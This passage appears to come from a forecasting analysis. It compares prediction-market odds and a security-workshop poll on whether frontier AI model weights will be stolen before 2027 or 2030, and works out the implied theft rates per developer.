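| Dean, workshop poll | By April 2025 | A state steals a frontier US model | Before 2030 | "Strong consensus" |
| Manifold | December 2025 | Public attribution of a weight theft to a Russian actor | Before 2030 | 50% |
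| Manifold | May 2026 | One of four developers discloses a theft | Before 2027 | 41% |
| Metaculus | September 2026 | Confirmed theft of OpenAI weights in one incident | Before 2027 | 7% |

The 50 per cent for Russia is very weak evidence, because hardly anyone had traded on the question. The 41 per cent comes from a busier market but looks too high. If it applied only to new thefts, it would imply about 0.23 announced thefts per developer per year. If one theft in ten became public, each developer would be losing its weights more than twice a year. On the same assumptions, one trader's estimate of 18 per cent implies nearly one theft per developer per year. Thefts from earlier in the market's life would also count, which lowers these rates somewhat. Traders may also think disclosure is much likelier than one in ten. Another trader, who put the chance at about 25 per cent, stressed that hackers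 must steal the weights and the company must then choose to announce the theft.

Dean's forecast concerns the theft itself, so it avoids the problem of disclosure. In the scenario, the US government learns of the theft within a month, and the developer responds by strengthening its security. The poll of security professionals is more useful for a base rate, but Dean's text doesn't state the percentages. If "strong consensus" meant an 80 per cent chance of at least one theft between April 2025 and the end of 2029, the rate across five developers would be about 0.07 thefts per developer per year. The participants were at workshops on AI security, which people who thought the danger small were probably less likely to attend.
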